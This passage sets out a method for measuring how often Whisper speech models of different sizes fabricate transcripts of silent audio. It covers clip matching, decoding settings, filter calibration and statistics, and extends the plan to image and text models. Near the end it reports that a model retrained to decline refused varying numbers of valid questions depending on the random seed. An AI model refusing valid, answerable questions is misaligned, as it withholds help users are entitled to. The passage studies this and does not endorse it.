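The five original Whisper sizes are a good starting point because they were trained on the same data and the correct transcript of a silent clip is always empty.

1. Run all five sizes on at least 1,000 recordings with speech and 1,000 without. With 50 silent clips, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 1,000, it is about 3.
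2. Take the silent clips from pauses in the same recordings that supply the speech, and match their lengths. Otherwise the models could separate the two groups by microphone or background noise. Add digital silence, music and street noise as separate groups, and report each one separately.
3. Fix the language, the number of candidate transcripts and all other decoding settings. Run everything once with Whisper's filter off, to see what the decoder writes, and once with it on.
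4. Publish the raw transcripts. For each size, report the share of silent clips with any output, the share with words, the share of speech clips with no output, and *d′*.
5. Adjust the filter so that every size discards the same share of real speech, such as 1%, and compare the fabrication rates again.
6. Choose the main comparison before looking at the results, count flips between sizes on the same clips, and correct for the number of comparisons.

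For images and text, the same plan needs each question in an answerable and an empty version, and at least two prompts, one neutral and one that allows the model to decline. The empty versions of image questions should include a black image, a missing image, and a mismatched image of the same kind. The empty version of a text question should omit one fact needed for the answer but otherwise keep the same wording. Models of all sizes should run at the same numerical precision, so that effects of compression aren't mistaken for effects of scale.

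Even this design would test only one training run at each size. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was retrained to decline, changing only the random seed greatly changed how many valid questions it refused. If full training runs vary as much, a difference between two released models could be due to chance rather than size. Ruling out chance would require training several copies at each size, which is affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest.
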